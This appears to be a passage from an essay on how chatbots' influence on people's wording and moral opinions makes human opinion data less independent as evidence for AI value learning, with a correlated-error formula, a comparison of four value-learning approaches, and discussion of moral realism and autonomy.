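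If researchers knew which sentences the assistant had added, they could remove them and recover the original evidence. Removing sentences no longer works once people have absorbed a model's wording or views. In unscripted conversation, podcasters have used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. A sentence that someone writes with those words, without a model's help, is still human writing. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove text by people who have always written that way. An absorbed opinion is even harder to filter out, because people can express it in their own words.

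### Why a thousand similar opinions count as ten

Shared influence also limits what researchers can learn by asking more people. Suppose that n people each estimate the same thing, such as how fair a policy is, with errors of the same typical size. If the average correlation between two people's errors is r, the n opinions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average. With independent errors of variance σ², the variance is σ²/n, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r.

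| Correlation | 100 opinions count as | 1,000 count as | 1 million count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, even a million people count as no more than 10. Including people from different traditions helps much more than adding people from the same one. If the 1,000 people came from ten traditions of 100 people each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each tradition and none between them, they would count as about 92.

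The formula doesn't apply to every question. A pollster who only wants to know what people now think about divorce needs a random sample, and it doesn't matter why people agree. The problem arises when someone treats opinions as evidence of something else, such as what is fair or what people would think without a model's influence. Even then, people may agree because each has noticed the same fact, not because they share an error. Researchers don't know how much chatbots increase the correlation between people's moral errors.

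### Four ways to learn values anyway

A developer could have a system learn values only from text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This would exclude nearly all text influenced by chatbots, except text with the wrong date. The best objection is that the evidence would get older every year. People change their minds for good reasons, and the system's values would not reflect any changes after the cutoff, or what people have learned from living with AI.

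Reweighting a corpus toward underrepresented groups would let the developer keep using new text, but it can't add anything those groups never wrote. Suppose a small community wrote 10 of 1,000 texts, and the developer gives those 10 half the total weight. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 texts then carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones, because those 10 texts now determine half the result. If some of the 10 are bad machine translations, like much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, reweighting amplifies their errors too.

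Researchers who ask people directly can choose whom to ask, so they aren't limited to people who could publish. However, the answers include whatever people have absorbed from models, and may not be stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life a transplant would add, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, the average rate at which people changed their answer to a repeated question ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher for harder questions.

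Some of those changes may have been improvements. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but choices alone don't show what caused the change. For example, the participants who gradually considered fewer features may have worked out what mattered most to them, or may have wanted to finish sooner.

The fourth option is to model how values change, as ProgressGym does. It is the only one of the four that learns from moral change. The strongest objection to it is that a trend in values doesn't justify continuing it. If chatbots had moved support for a view from 40% to 50%, a forecasting system could aim for 60% and push people further in the same direction.

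Asking people directly seems the best of the four, because researchers can ask for reasons and can randomly vary how much AI help people get before they answer. Old text would be a useful supplement, since it can show how much opinions have changed and preserve views that no one alive can explain.

### Is convergence progress?

Whether a loss of moral variety is bad depends partly on whether moral realism is correct, meaning that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have moved toward liberal values over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths. If he is right, some loss of variety is progress, such as the disappearance of the view that slavery is acceptable.

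But convergence supports realism only if people reached the same view at least partly independently. If ten societies come to agree because they all consult similar models, their agreement is little better as evidence than one society's opinion. A realist therefore has a reason to value diversity as evidence. John Stuart Mill made the related argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that an unpopular opinion may be true or contain part of the truth, and that even a false one makes people remember why they believe the opposite.

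Constructivists believe that moral truths depend on the attitudes of people who hold values. Sharon Street defends this kind of view in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues that evolution has strongly shaped what people value, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their values matched truths independent of their attitudes. If she is right, there may be no single set of values for everyone to converge on.

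Communities may also create some values. In *The Practice of Value* (2003), Joseph Raz argues that some values exist only because social practices sustain them or once did. Nobody could have appreciated excellence in chess before there was chess. If Raz is right, losing a tradition takes away part of what there was to learn, as well as some of the evidence. His argument doesn't imply that every practice is good, since a community can sustain a cruel one.

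The disagreement affects how people would want to preserve a dying tradition. A realist might be satisfied with a good record of its insights and arguments. Someone who thinks the tradition created its values would want people to keep practicing it, because a written description may not be enough for outsiders to understand what was good about it. Both have reason to be cautious about losing a tradition, since people can still reject it later if it survives but may be unable to revive it once it has disappeared.

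### When a changed value is still one's own

People have always taken values from parents, books and friends, so influence alone doesn't make a value someone else's. Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes the desire didn't control them. On this view, when a chatbot persuades someone to stop eating meat, the new value is their own if they want to be moved by that value.

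But the chatbot could have shaped that endorsement too. John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) addresses this problem by looking at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't have resisted its development had they paid attention to it and reflected without self-deception. An open argument with a chatbot can pass this test, but a secretly biased autocomplete tool would fail it for anyone who would have objected to the bias, even if they now like their new opinion.

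A person can also lose a value without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone whose AI assistant works badly in Hakka might come to feel that speaking Hakka doesn't matter much. If this happens without their noticing, their new indifference is poor evidence that Hakka never mattered to them.

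Requiring people to understand a new value before they pursue it would be too strict. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can rationally work toward values they don't yet fully grasp, as a student might take a music class to learn to love music. An AI tutor could help the student do this, and the student's later love of music would be their own.

These tests apply to one person at a time, so they can't show whether a population's agreement is good evidence. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant about eating meat, consider its argument carefully and change their minds. Each may have made the new view their own. But if the argument contains a mistake that is hard to spot, most of them will have missed it, so the number who agree is little evidence of whether the view is right.
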